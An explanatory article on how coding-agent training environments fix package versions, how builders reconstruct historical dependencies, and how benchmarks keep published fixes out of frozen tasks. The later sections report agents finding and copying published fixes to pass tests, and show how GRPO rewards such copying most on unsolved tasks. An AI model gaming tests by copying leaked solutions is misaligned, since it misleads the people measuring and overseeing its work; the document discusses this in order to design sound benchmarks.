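# Frozen Package Versions in the Training of Coding Agents, and How Agents Perform When Versions Change

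## How coding agents are trained, and why their package versions are fixed

A coding agent is a language model that works on software through a harness, the program that connects the model to files, commands and tools. Developers train coding agents in part by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a programming task, automatic tests check whether it succeeded, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make successful behaviour more likely. Most of these tasks involve packages, also called dependencies, which are code written by other people that a project installs and relies on. Each task keeps its packages at exact versions throughout training, while maintainers continue to release new versions, some of which break programs that used to work.

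### A program that stopped working

EBISPOT's *GWAS summary statistics file validator* is a small Python program that checks tables of results from genome-wide association studies, which look for links between genetic variants and traits. It handles the tables with pandas, a widely used data package. The program's tests pass in an environment rebuilt to match 11 April 2023, with pandas 1.3.5, but the same code fails in one for 31 July 2025, with pandas 2.3.1. Fujii, Morishita and colleagues (2026) present it as a sample task from *TimeMachine-bench*, their benchmark of Python projects whose tests fail after their packages are updated. More than a third of the working projects they tried failed this way.

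The tests fail because the validator uses features that pandas 2.0.0 removed. It adds a row to a table by calling the append method on a DataFrame, the pandas table object. The pandas documentation marks append as deprecated from version 1.4.0, meaning that it still works but users should stop relying on it. pandas' *What's new in 2.0.0 (April 3, 2023)* (2023) lists its removal, with the advice to use concat instead. The same release removed two arguments, error_bad_lines and warn_bad_lines, which the validator passes to the function that reads its input files. After one error is fixed, the tests run until they reach the next.

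The repair replaces the call to append with pd.concat, which joins a list of tables into one, and removes the obsolete arguments. A programmer with eight years of Python experience rated the repair in the benchmark's easiest class, under 15 minutes of work. The new call also works on older versions of pandas. In *Px pandas2*, a change to the charting package Plotly, alexcjohnson (2023) made the same substitution a month after append was removed and noted that concat had been available since at least version 0.13. This part of the release would not have broken code that already used concat.

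A breaking change is one that makes code written for an earlier version fail or behave differently. Version drift is the growing gap between the versions a program was written for, or an agent was trained with, and the versions now in use.

### How a project ends up with particular versions

Version 2.0.0 of pandas came out eight days before the validator's "old" date of 11 April 2023, so a fresh installation on that date could have picked it up and failed at once. It got 1.3.5 instead, almost certainly because the validator's own files, or those of another package it uses, declared a limit on the pandas version.

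Such limits are set in the manifest, the file that lists the packages a project needs and the versions it accepts. In Python this is usually requirements.txt, pyproject.toml or setup.py. The entry "pandas" allows any version, "pandas>=1.3,<2.0" allows a range, and "pandas==1.3.5" allows only that release, which is called a pinned version. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Version specifiers* requires tools to compare version numbers part by part, as integers, so 0.9.10 comes after 0.9.2.

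A manifest seldom determines every package version, because the packages it lists have dependencies of their own. The resolver, the part of a package manager that picks versions satisfying every declared range, works out the full set. *More on Dependency Resolution*, from the documentation for pip, Python's standard installer, describes the procedure. The resolver takes a candidate version of one package, checks what that version requires, moves to the next package, and backs up to try another candidate when two requirements clash. In the worst case the search is intractable (the problem is NP-hard), and it is harder for pip because pip has to download many packages just to learn what they depend on. Among acceptable candidates, pip prefers later versions, so the same unpinned line in a manifest can install a different version after a new release.

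*PEP 665*, a proposal for a Python lock file, describes how two developers on one project can unintentionally end up with different versions of a package. The first developer installs the package on Monday, when version 1 is the newest. The second installs it on Wednesday, when version 2 comes out.

Pinning prevents this if it covers indirect dependencies too. pip's *Repeatable Installs* recommends generating the list of packages from a working installation, so that it includes every installed package and not only those the project requested. A lock file does the same job more strictly by recording the exact version chosen for every package. Python has had a standard lock file format since April 2025, which the Python Packaging User Guide's *pylock.toml Specification* describes. In its example, a user requests cattrs and numpy, and the lock file also lists attrs because cattrs needs it. Each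 entry includes a version and a hash, a fingerprint of the file that lets the installer detect any substitution.

Pins only postpone the problem, though. To build their 2025 environments, Fujii and colleagues had to remove the pins and upper version limits from the manifests and delete the lock files, because many of the projects would otherwise have kept installing their old packages. They then let the resolver choose from a registry (the public server that packages are downloaded from) filtered by date.

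### One training episode

Training environments, by contrast, keep everything fixed. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes in detail how this works for an open-weight model that the company built largely for coding.

At Reflection, training tasks are built mostly by another agent. The agent starts from a change that a developer made to a repository and goes back to the commit, or saved state of the code, just before that change. It reads the manifests and build settings, installs what the project needs, and writes a verifier, the set of tests that decides success. It then packs the result into a container image, a stored file system from which a computer can start any number of identical, isolated copies. The tests must fail on the old code and pass once the developer's change, the reference patch, is applied. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which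 describes a system for running such training on modest hardware, applies a similar rule and accepts an environment only if the reference patch passes every test in it.

Suppose the task is to fix a bug in the validator. A rollout, one complete attempt, begins when the training system starts a fresh copy of the environment and gives the model the task text, a report that the program rejects a file it should accept. The model responds with an action, such as searching the code. The harness carries out the action and returns the output, and the model chooses its next action. OpenEnv, an open framework for building such environments, exposes them through three calls: reset starts an episode, step performs an action, and state returns the current state. Half of Beam's rollouts finished within about 12 minutes, while roughly 2% took more than an hour.

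When the agent stops, the system extracts its patch, applies it in a separate environment and runs the held-out tests there, tests that the agent could not see. If they pass, the attempt earns a reward. (Reflection adds a second model that looks for cheating in patches that pass, and a small charge for length.)

One reward on its own teaches little, since passing an easy task is no achievement. The method that Reflection uses belongs to a family called GRPO, group relative policy optimization, which deals with this by running the same task several times and comparing the attempts with each other. In the usual form, the score that drives learning is

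A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where r is the reward of one rollout. Say that eight rollouts attempt the validator bug and two pass. The mean reward is 0.25, each passing attempt scores about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. The update then makes the actions in the two good attempts more likely and those in the other six less likely. If all eight pass, or all eight fail, a plain pass-or-fail reward leaves nothing to compare and the group teaches nothing. Reflection filters out tasks that mostly produce such groups.

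Training a coding agent can take many rollouts. Yuan and colleagues ran eight rollouts on each of 16 tasks, so a single model update needed 128 separate environments. Reflection generated more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks.

### What a moving package does to the reward

Suppose the validator task had left pandas unpinned and each environment had installed its packages afresh. On 2 April 2023 the resolver would have selected a 1.5 release, which still has `append`. Two days later it would have selected 2.0.0, which does not. An agent's correct patch for the reported bug would have passed on the first date and failed on the second, and so would the reference patch.

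If the whole group runs after the new pandas release, every rollout fails, and the task is wasted because it looks too hard for the model. A release that arrives while a group is still running does more damage. If six of eight rollouts produce a correct patch and the pandas version is fixed, each correct patch scores about +0.58. But if three of those six run with the new version and fail, each of the three scores about −0.77, the same as the two wrong patches. The update then pushes the model away from three correct solutions and towards whatever distinguishes the three that passed, which may be only phrasing or the order in which the agent opened files.

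Reflection says tasks should have "zero noise in their rewards" and that a verifier should always give the same reward for the same answer. In its terminal tasks, where the agent works through a command line, a script containing the reference solution must earn full reward in five runs out of five, and a script that does nothing must earn zero just as reliably. During training, the company also looks for rollouts with near-identical patches but different grades. Checks like the five runs catch unstable tests and time limits that are too tight, but they can't catch problems caused by later package releases. Preventing those problems requires fixing the package versions, which takes almost no extra work when every rollout starts from a container image built once. The resolver selects the versions when the image is built and doesn't run again unless someone reruns it.

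This is a good reason to freeze package versions within a group, since the comparison needs all of the group's rollouts to use the same packages. The formula doesn't require different tasks, or even separate groups on the same task, to use the same pandas version.

### Fixed within a task, different between tasks

Different tasks often use different images. SWE-Gym, a training collection of about 2,400 tasks, has a separate image for each task, and its builders configured the dependencies task by task, according to Yuan and colleagues. SWE-smith gets about 50,000 tasks from 128 repositories by letting many of them share an image, so it presumably offers less variety per task. Reflection drew candidate tasks from both, along with several other collections and its own. An agent trained on such a mixture may well encounter pandas 1.3.5 in one task and 2.x in another. Versions are frozen within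 each task but can differ between tasks, so it is wrong to claim that these agents only ever see one version of each package.

Frozen training leaves out change within a task. The agent never sees the same repository with different package versions, and it never sees a patch that earned a reward last month fail this month. The question is therefore whether an agent trained on tasks with fixed package versions does worse when versions change than it would have if the versions in its training tasks had changed too. A poor score on a program like the validator doesn't answer this by itself, because it can have at least three different causes.

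One possible cause is old knowledge from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text and code collected up to some date. Years of published pandas code call append, so a model trained on that code may write append into a project that runs pandas 2.3.1, even if it had never gone through reinforcement learning.

Habits learned in frozen environments are another possible cause. With pandas 1.3.5 in the container, append and concat earn the same reward, and append does not even print a warning, because it was only deprecated in 1.4.0. Checking the installed version takes a step and does not help on that task, so an agent trained on many such tasks could learn not to check. But it could also learn to check, because versions differ so much from task to task. This explanation therefore needs evidence.

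Or the task may just be hard. Even an agent with current knowledge and good habits would have trouble in an unfamiliar code base where fixing one error reveals another and there are few tests to guide it.

Researchers can distinguish outdated knowledge, a habit learned from frozen versions, and plain task difficulty, at least roughly, by when the failure appears and what reduces it. Outdated knowledge should hurt a model as much before reinforcement learning as after it, and up-to-date documentation should help. A habit learned from frozen versions should appear or grow during reinforcement learning and weaken when training varies the versions. If the task is simply difficult, the failure should persist despite both remedies. Test design also matters. Fujii and colleagues give the model the exact Python and package versions at every turn, so an agent that fails their form of the validator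 task cannot have failed because it didn't look up the versions.

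## Building a frozen environment and choosing its versions

Before an agent can train on an old project, someone has to get that project running again. This is the most laborious part of building a coding task, and choosing package versions is central to it. The choice is easy to miss because an installer selects versions automatically when nobody specifies them.

### From a commit to a saved image

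Like Reflection, most collections start from the commit just before a developer's change. In these collections, the change is a merged pull request, which is a proposed change that the project's maintainers accepted. It must change tests as well as code, because those tests later determine whether an agent has succeeded. The edits to test files become the test patch, and the rest become the reference patch.

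Next, the builder looks for setup instructions, which are scattered across the README, the manifest and the configuration for continuous integration, the service that runs the project's tests after every change. The builder uses these instructions to pick a base image with a suitable version of the language, choose the package versions and install everything.

The tests are then run without and with the reference patch, as they are at Reflection. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025), which describes a collection of about 21,000 Python tasks, also requires that the patch break no test that passed before.

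Compiled languages need a rebuild between the patch and the tests. A C++ project keeps running its old binary until someone recompiles it, so without a rebuild, a correct patch would seem to change nothing. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) extends the collection to 20 languages and uses its setup agent to add this step.

Because one good run could be luck, the V2 pipeline runs each task three times and keeps it only if the results are identical. This removed 970 of 33,049 tasks, about 3%. Finally, the builder saves the container as an image. The first SWE-rebench pipeline also records the exact version of every installed package at this point, so that someone can rebuild the environment later without having the resolver choose versions again.

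V2 started this stage with 583,809 pull requests that appeared suitable, but only 41,349 of them (7%) produced a working environment in which at least one test went from failing to passing.

### Who works out the setup

At first, researchers set up environments by hand. For SWE-bench, the benchmark of GitHub issues whose format most later collections copied, they built one for each version of a project. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) report in *SWE-bench Goes Live!* that SWE-Gym took more than 200 hours of such work for 11 repositories, and that 68 expert annotators needed about a year to produce the 1,632 tasks of Multi-SWE-bench. They also object that one environment per version is too coarse, since two commits under the same version number may need different libraries.

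In the first SWE-rebench, Badertdinov and colleagues used a language model to write the installation recipes. They too grouped tasks by version (1.2.3 and 1.2.7 both count as 1.2) and used the most recent commit in each group, because late commits often contain fixes to the environment. The model picked out the files likely to contain installation instructions and wrote a recipe from them. If the recipe failed, the model revised it using the error log. With up to three candidate recipes per task, this method produced a working recipe for at least one task in 31% of repositories.

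A setup agent works inside the container instead, and gets the output of each command before choosing the next. In RepoLaunch, the system behind SWE-bench-Live, a model first identifies the relevant files and then selects a base image. An agent installs packages in a live shell and runs the tests, searching the web or the project's issue tracker when it gets stuck. A second agent determines the test command, checks the results, and returns any failures to the first agent. When the tests pass, the system saves the container as an image.

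For V2, Badertdinov and colleagues compared an interactive agent with a fixed recipe pipeline on 103 tasks that already had correct handwritten setups. They checked whether each automatic setup reproduced exactly the same set of tests going from failing to passing. The pipeline succeeded on 12.1% of tasks at the first try and 15.7% within ten tries, while the agent, using the same model, succeeded on 27.1% and 62.7%. Extra attempts barely help the pipeline, presumably because it reads the same shortlist of files each time and misses the same things, whereas an agent can take a different route on each attempt. The usual failures were a wrong compiler or language version, missing system libraries, the wrong starting folder in a repository that holds several projects, private registries that require a password, and stopping at a setup that only looked complete.

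In *DOCKSMITH*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a model specifically to build environments. One agent gathers information, a second writes the Dockerfile (the build recipe for an image), a third writes the test script and a fourth interprets the results. A controller steps in when the same agents keep running without progress, and a memory supplies examples of setups that worked for earlier projects. On Multi-Docker-Eval, an environment-building benchmark, the system got tests to go from failing to passing in 39.72% of tasks, compared with 19.46% for the same model before this training. It succeeded on 63% of Go tasks and 51% of Python tasks, but on only 19% of Java tasks and 16% of C++ tasks, where compilers and system libraries cause most of the problems.

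General coding agents have since become good at writing Dockerfiles that build. In *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (2026), Claude Code did this for 171 of 200 repositories, compared with 180 for the specialised system Graph2Env and 111 for a simple tool that reads a project's import statements. But *EnvAgent* (2026) points out that an image can build and start while still lacking something the project needs, which is why the runs before and after the reference patch matter so much.

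### Where the versions come from in recent training collections

The first SWE-rebench mostly installs whichever package versions were newest on the day the image was built. The recipe follows any version limits the project declares, the resolver chooses the rest, and the pipeline records the result afterwards. Tasks that the newer packages have broken fail validation and drop out of the collection, so an agent trained on the remaining tasks rarely sees a project that version drift has already broken.

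V2 infers one installation procedure per repository, from the latest task, and reuses it for all the older ones. Its tasks run from 2014 to 2025, so install commands that an agent worked out on recent code may be used on code several years older. Scale-SWE, the collection described in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026), reuses whole images. Its builder agent creates images for some pull requests and runs the tests of the others in the nearest existing image. These shortcuts save a great deal of work, but a task's packages may belong to a neighbouring commit instead of its own.

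OpenSWE, by contrast, builds an environment for every task. In *daVinci-Env*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prepared base images for Python 2.7 and for every version from 3.5 to 3.14, and copied each repository in from a local store so that a network failure could not break a build. They noticed that their agent revised the list of dependencies far more often than the rest of the Dockerfile, which means it finds versions by trial and error. A set of versions is good enough if the tests fail and pass when they should. Another agent then reads the logs for false successes, such as a test script that always reports a pass.

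Building 45,320 OpenSWE environments cost $891,000, or about $20 each. V2's setup agent cost about $1,900 in model calls for 21,692 repositories. The two sums aren't directly comparable, because V2 also needed about 26,400 hours of computing to build and validate images, but costs like these tempt builders to share environments. Old projects are especially slow to set up. According to *MEnvAgent* (2026), resolving the dependencies of a single legacy repository can take several hours.

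Some builders control the versions deliberately. *PROBE* (2026), a study of the bugs that coding agents find, instructs its setup agent to pin every package, including indirect dependencies, to a version that was installable on the snapshot date. Otherwise, each rebuild would install later packages in an environment meant to match that date.

Without such control, fixes that once worked can stop building. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair*, Zhu, Karpovich and colleagues (2025) at LinkedIn collected about 1,000 broken builds from the company's own repositories, together with the fixes that had repaired them. When they reran the fixes, 40% no longer built, while about 1% of the old failures now built without any fix. The causes they list include manifests with wildcards, which accept any release, and a service that upgraded dependencies automatically. Pinning the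 wildcards and turning off the service recovered only about 20% of the failed fixes. The researchers also blame varying infrastructure, and pinning a package now does not restore the version that a wildcard selected when the fix was first built.

Pinning also sets only the starting packages, and the agent can still change versions as it works. In the LinkedIn data, dependencies caused 81% of the errors, and the agent had a tool for upgrading them, which it used often after training.

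### How a date-filtered index works

To recover last year's versions, a builder needs the resolver to choose as it would have chosen then. Changing what the registry offers the resolver is better than reimplementing it, because a reimplementation may choose different versions. *A Large Scale Analysis of Semantic Versioning in NPM* (Pinckney, Cassano and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier reimplementation of the resolver in npm, the JavaScript package manager, that built the same dependency tree as the real one for only 90.58% of 15,673 libraries.

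Suppose a project requires pandas without a version limit, and the builder wants the packages available on 2 April 2023, the day before pandas 2.0.0 came out.

1. The builder points pip at a proxy, a server that stands between pip and the real registry, and gives the proxy the date. In the npm version the date is simply part of the registry address.
2. pip requests the list of pandas releases. The proxy fetches the full list from PyPI, deletes every release published after 2 April 2023 and passes on the rest.
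3. pip applies its ordinary rule and takes the newest acceptable release. Since 2.0.0 is missing from the list, it takes a 1.5 release.
4. pip reads what that release requires and requests the lists for those packages, numpy among them. The proxy cuts each list at the same date, and this continues through all the indirect dependencies.
5. pip downloads and installs the files it has chosen.

The fourth step makes the method powerful. A builder who only wrote `pandas<2.0` in the manifest would control the version of pandas, but numpy and the other dependencies could still be installed at their current versions.

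Fujii and colleagues used a ready-made proxy of this kind, pypi-timemachine, for both of their dates. RepoLaunch sets the cutoff at the time of the task's starting commit, and Zhang and colleagues report that this considerably raised the share of setups that succeeded. The Python installer uv has a built-in option, exclude-newer, that does the same without a separate proxy.

Packagist, the package registry for the web programming language PHP, saves space by storing some version records only as differences from other records. An old version's list of requirements may therefore depend on text stored under a newer version, and a proxy that deletes the newer record first will damage that list. The proxy has to expand all the records before it applies the cutoff.

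A date filter also covers only what the registry serves. The language version, compiler, system libraries and package manager come from the base image. As *EnvAgent* notes, a manifest can omit a compiler the project needs, and a prebuilt package may require a newer glibc (the basic C library on most Linux systems) than the base image contains.

### The same PHP projects with old and new packages

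In *Yesterday's Code, Today's Dependencies*, Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar (2026) tested how much difference the cutoff makes in PHP by changing only how package versions were selected. For each package on Packagist, they took the latest stable release from before PHP 8.0, which came out in November 2020. They kept releases that had tests, had no lock file and included PHP 7.4 in their continuous integration. They then installed each release twice from the same saved copy of the registry. Newest-allowed selection, which they call "modern", let Composer, the PHP package manager, choose from every version in the copy. Release-date selection hid everything published after the project's own release. The source code, the declared version ranges, PHP 7.4 and Composer 2 stayed the same.

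Of 3,660 releases, 47.8% passed their tests with the newest allowed packages and 54.9% passed with packages from the release date. There were 349 releases that passed only with the release-date packages and 88 that passed only with the newest allowed ones. All 349 also installed without trouble with the newest allowed packages, so a builder who checked only the installation would have missed the test failures. The newer packages were all within version ranges that the project or one of its dependencies had declared acceptable.

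The two installations of a typical release differed in 53 packages. To check that the upgrades caused the failures, the researchers started from the working installations and upgraded packages in ever smaller groups, looking for the smallest upgrade request that still broke the tests. They found one for 334 of the 349.

Many of the 88 losses have little to do with libraries. In 51 cases, the release-date installation involved an old plugin that Composer 2 refuses to load, and switching to Composer 1 fixed 50 of them. With that fallback, the advantage of release-date selection grew from 7.1 to 10.9 percentage points. The package manager's own version therefore matters too, and a date-filtered index does not control it.

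Tests can pass even when the packages are not the historical ones, so Mahmud and colleagues also took a separate group of releases that had lock files, hid the locks and compared the reconstructed versions with the locked ones. Release-date selection recovered 80.7% of the locked versions on average, and newest-allowed selection recovered 13.5%. Always taking the oldest permitted version recovered only 22.6%, so a preference for older versions is a poor substitute for using the date. Among the versions that release-date selection got wrong and whose dates could be compared, 3,494 were too new and 20 were too old, because developers often write the lock some time before they publish the release.

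### One warning that stops the tests

The second half of the study is more relevant to anyone who tests agents on migration, the work of moving a project to newer software. The researchers took the releases that passed on PHP 7.4 under both policies and switched them to PHP 8.3 without changing the installed packages. The same test runner worked for both installations in 1,191 pairs. In 179 of these (15.0%), only one installation passed, and in all but one of those cases it was the one with the newer packages.

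That direction is expected, since newer packages are more likely to support a newer PHP. The effect on a benchmark is larger than one would expect from the 15%. A migration benchmark typically collects projects that pass before the upgrade and fail after it. Release-date selection yields 430 such projects and newest-allowed selection yields 253. The two sets share 252 projects, or 58.5% of the 431 that appear in either set.

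Most of the difference comes from PHP deprecation notices that stop the tests in the older installation. Since version 8.1, PHP has issued a notice when a class overrides certain built-in methods without a compatible return type. The program would normally continue, but Laravel, a popular framework for PHP websites, installs an error handler that turns such notices into exceptions, which stop the tests. Laravel projects rely on a package called symfony/http-foundation, and its older releases contain such methods, so the tests stop when packages from 2020 run on PHP 8.3. Later releases avoid the notice, so the tests continue in the newer installation.

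This kind of notice stopped the release-date installation in 130 of the 178 pairs where only the newer packages passed. The handler was Laravel's in 129 of them, and the notice came from symfony/http-foundation in 121. Without those 130 pairs, the rate of disagreement falls from 15.0% to 4.6%. The 15% therefore partly reflects the share of Laravel projects in the sample (about a quarter of the pairs), and the rate could be very different for another language or mix of frameworks.

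The researchers patched the handler so that notices no longer stopped the tests, and 44 of 129 installations then passed. The other 85 ran further but failed for another reason, usually a type error in the date library Carbon. An agent given the historical version of such a project may face two problems in sequence, neither of which occurs in the modernised version.

Composer normally checks whether packages declare support for the installed PHP version. The researchers had to bypass this check because it would have rejected all 1,191 release-date installations and 738 of the newer ones. They also compared sets of tasks without running migration agents on them, so the effect on scores is unknown. Missing index records are another risk for anyone who builds a mirror. The researchers report that records missing from their Composer 1 index made Composer 1 look 7.1 points worse than Composer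 2 under release-date selection. After they restored the records, Composer 1 was 3.9 points better.

### Notebooks where going back did not help

A study of machine-learning notebooks seems to contradict all this. In *Automated Modernization of Machine Learning Engineering Notebooks for Reproducibility*, Jin, Wang and Nie (2026) reran 12,106 notebooks from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. In a recent copy of Kaggle's container, 26% reproduced their original score. When the researchers restored the package versions from the date of submission, only 12% did. They conclude that such backporting is not a reliable remedy.

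Their procedure was quite different from a date-filtered index, however. A Kaggle notebook has no manifest, so the researchers used a tool to guess the packages from the import statements. They then capped each package at its newest release before the submission date. They did not cap indirect dependencies, which allows combinations of old and new packages that never existed together. They also had to guess the Python version, and chose the newest series available on the submission date. A notebook from 1 October 2021 got Python 3.9, although Kaggle may well have been running something older. Finally, they installed the packages in today's container, and 365 environments could not be built. In the PHP study, the projects declared their own requirements, the filter applied to every package, and the language version was known.

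The notebook study's comparison also put the older environment at a disadvantage, because the "new" environment was an image that Kaggle maintains so that its packages work together. The PHP study instead compared two fresh dependency resolutions, neither of which anyone maintained.

The number of notebooks that ran without any error fell only slightly, from 1,907 in the current container to 1,851 after backporting. Most of the net loss came from notebooks that raised an error but still produced the right score, whose number fell from 1,900 to 515. Requiring a matching score is a stricter test than requiring a clean run, and it detects changes in numerical behaviour that a typical test suite would miss.

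Mahmud and colleagues make a similar reply, pointing to the guessed Python versions and to date limits that covered only the imported packages. I think they are right about the main difference, but nobody has run the Kaggle notebooks against a fully filtered index, so the explanation remains an inference. The notebook study is still a fair warning about projects that don't declare their dependencies, because a date limit only helps select versions of packages that the builder has correctly identified.

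### Which policy for which purpose

If a project has a lock file, the builder should normally use it, because it is the only direct record of what the developers installed. In the PHP study, 326 releases passed with their own lock files. Of these, 13.5% did not pass when versions were reconstructed from the release date, and 24.5% did not pass with the newest allowed versions. However, 82.9% of the PHP releases with a manifest had no lock file.

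A lock also covers only one package manager. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2024), in *Reproducibility of Build Environments through Space and Time*, recommend tools such as Nix, which describe the whole build environment, including compilers and system libraries. They rebuilt 14,452 of the 14,461 packages that had originally built from a 2017 snapshot of the Nix package collection, though they took the dependencies from a cache of stored builds. A saved container image also preserves the whole build environment, but only as long as nobody needs to rebuild the image. Badertdinov and colleagues expect to rebuild their images periodically, and warn that external repositories and system packages may have changed or disappeared by then.

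Choosing versions by release date is the sensible default for an old bug fix without a lock file. The developers wrote the reference patch and its tests against packages from around the time of the fix, and more tasks pass validation with those versions. The commit date is a better cutoff than the date of the next release, because the PHP reconstructions consistently erred towards versions that were too new. Choosing by release date also suits a migration benchmark meant to include everything that has broken since.

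Newest-allowed selection suits a builder who wants agents to work with the packages a fresh installation would bring in now. It loses some tasks and removes some migration problems before the agent starts work. Pinned projects still keep their old packages, and the builder has to save the resolved versions for any later rebuild.

A builder can use more than one policy per project. In the PHP study, 1,662 releases passed on PHP 7.4 under both policies. Each release had the same source code under both, but usually dozens of its packages were at different versions. For projects like these, a builder could save two frozen images of the same task.

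## Keeping solutions out of frozen tasks

Freezing a task at an old commit keeps its packages from changing, but by the time an agent attempts the task, someone has already published a fix for the bug. If the agent can find that fix, it can pass the tests without solving the bug itself.

### Where the answers are

One task in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that experts checked by hand, comes from Django, a Python web framework. The task's held-out tests use a parameter called edit_only, which Django's developers added in the change that the agent has to reproduce. That change is in the later commits of the Django repository, in a pull request on GitHub, and in Django 4.1, which anyone can install from PyPI. The release notes also describe the new parameter. Model developers eventually collect much of this text for pretraining.

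Agents have found and copied published fixes. This inflates benchmark scores, but it does more harm in training, where rewarding copying makes it more common. Suppose seven of eight rollouts fail to fix a hard bug and the eighth copies the published fix. Under the GRPO formula, the copying rollout gets an advantage of about +2.65. If two rollouts had solved the bug without copying, each would have gotten +1.73. Copying therefore gets the largest advantages on tasks the model can't yet solve.

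### How SWE-Time separates building from solving

*SWE-Time* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark with unusually thorough barriers against solutions leaking into its tasks. In 631 of its 1,661 cases, the agent reads a report of something that used to work and has to name the commit that broke it. In one report, assigning a value to part of a pandas series of unsigned integers kept its type as uint64 in version 0.19.2 but changed it to int64 in 0.21.0.

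The builders need to know the answer, so they work in a separate environment with the complete history and the tools to build the project. They start from the commit that a developer blamed on GitHub, then repeatedly check for the symptom in that commit and the one just before it. They accept the case only if the symptom consistently appears in the blamed commit and not in the earlier one.

The agent works in a different environment. For the pandas case, its copy of the repository ends just after the report, so it includes the faulty commit but not the later fix. The builders delete commit identifiers, links and the developer's findings from the report and leave the rest in the developer's own words. They also screen release notes and other documents in the repository. An automatic check confirms that the faulty commit is reachable and that the first commit after the cutoff isn't. During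 the run, the system blocks GitHub and other outside sources, allowing only the connections the evaluation needs. It installs the grading files after the agent has finished. A person reviews every case for indirect clues.

In the other 1,030 cases, the agent has to predict which automated GitHub workflows a requested change would trigger, and nobody has made that change yet at the task's date. For these cases, Xiao and colleagues remove the entire Git history and supply only the files as they stood before the change.

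Removing the solution makes some tasks unusable. One report about CPython, the standard Python interpreter, contained little besides the developer's search for the faulty commit. That search revealed the answer, but removing it would have left no problem to investigate, so the builders rejected the case.

Removing history also removes legitimate evidence. When the researchers deleted the old code and diffs but left the list of commits with their dates and messages, Claude Opus 4.8's score on a 300-case sample fell from 62.0% to 28.0%. Most bug fixing depends less on history than this task does, but programmers often look up why a line of code changed, and an agent trained without history gets no practice at doing that.

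The same experiment gives a rough idea of how much the model remembers. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that models may have seen these public repositories during pretraining, which isolating the container cannot undo. But a model that remembered the faulty commit could have picked it from the list without seeing any code, so recall alone probably explains no more than the 28.0%. Informative commit messages must account for part of that figure.

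### What the other defences cost

Evaluators who can't seal the container may turn off individual tools. The SWE-rebench leaderboard (2026) disables web search for two commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex. Web search couldn't be disabled for a third, Junie, so the staff checked by hand that its runs had not relied on web pages beyond the task's own repository. In an earlier round, Claude Code failed one or two of 47 tasks by running out of time after it tried to use a prohibited tool or waited for a user's approval. Blocking particular sites is also imperfect, since it only works for copies of the code that the evaluator knows about.

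Removing the network is simpler and stricter. Badertdinov and colleagues put every dependency into the V2 images so that tests can run without downloading anything. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* describes an even more restricted setting, in which the agent must rebuild a program that it can run, without access to the source code, history or internet.

These measures don't help if the model saw the fix in training, so some benchmarks use only recent tasks. Badertdinov and colleagues compare each task's date with the model's release date and flag any score that includes older tasks. The release date is a safe cutoff, but tasks soon become too old for testing new models. For example, tasks from February were already too old for GPT-5.4, dated 5 March 2026.

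The benchmark therefore needs a steady supply of new tasks. Andriushchenko (2026), in *SWE-rebench leaderboard*, describes 860 tasks released in monthly batches, and Zhang and colleagues also planned monthly updates for SWE-bench-Live. The batches can be small. SWE-rebench had 57 tasks for February 2026, so a score near 65% has a standard error of about six points from the choice of tasks alone. The leaderboard lists an error of 0.66 points for its top model because that figure covers only the variation between repeated runs on the same tasks. Models that attempt the same 57 tasks can be compared more precisely than the six-point error suggests, but a change of a few points from one month to the next may only reflect the different tasks.

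A builder can also avoid published solutions from the start. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) presents 100 change requests that engineers wrote specially for existing projects, 76 of them private. *Introducing Real-SWE* (Specific Labs, 2026) describes a benchmark built on code licensed from companies. The benchmark has only ten tasks, which suggests that such material is hard to obtain. Outsiders also can't check tasks that stay private.

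### When documentation gives away the answer

A programmer moving the GWAS validator to pandas 2 would look up the fix in the release notes. An agent in a container without network access can't do this. It can still practice useful habits, such as listing the installed versions, reading the installed packages' source code and trying things out. But while cutting off the network makes the reward trustworthy, it also means the agent gets no practice in finding out which release is current or whether a newer one has fixed a bug.

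Blocking only the answers is hard, because the same page can be an answer or ordinary documentation, depending on the date of the task. The Django 4.1 release notes reveal the solution to the edit_only task, but they are also the first thing to read when upgrading a website to Django 4.1.

A date-filtered index could resolve part of this conflict. The builder would leave the agent connected to a registry containing nothing released after the task's date, and to documentation saved on that date. The agent could then practise looking things up without finding anything newer than the task. This is more work than disconnecting the container, and one newer page in the saved documentation could leak the solution again.

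For newly written or private tasks, the builder could give the agent full web access, since the solutions aren't online. But then the agent could install a package released that morning, and the reward for the same patch might change from one day to the next.

### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

Contamination is the presence of test tasks or their solutions in a model's training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination and faulty tests as the two reasons for abandoning the benchmark, which the company had published in August 2024.

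Engineers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Most often the tests required details that the task description left out. For example, one set of tests imports a function called get_annotation. The description never mentions that name, so a correct solution fails if it gives the function a different one.

To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task, for 15 turns each. GPT-5 could see the reference patch, so for the strongest cases a second model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. GPT-5.2 recalled the exact condition that one fix had added to Django's login code. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from a change to the astronomy package Astropy word for word. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identifier and reproduced the corrected pattern for valid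 usernames.

This is convincing evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but much weaker evidence about how that affected their scores. OpenAI reports that models are more likely to solve problems they have seen, but doesn't estimate how many points they gain. A model that recites a patch under persistent questioning may not recall it during ordinary work. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that leaderboards publish their leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset, which would help to measure the effect on scores.

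Contamination matters most where the tests are faulty. If a test requires a name that the description omits, a model that has memorized the fix can pass when a better programmer who has never seen it fails. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The model's reasoning on the edit_only task described the parameter as "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2".

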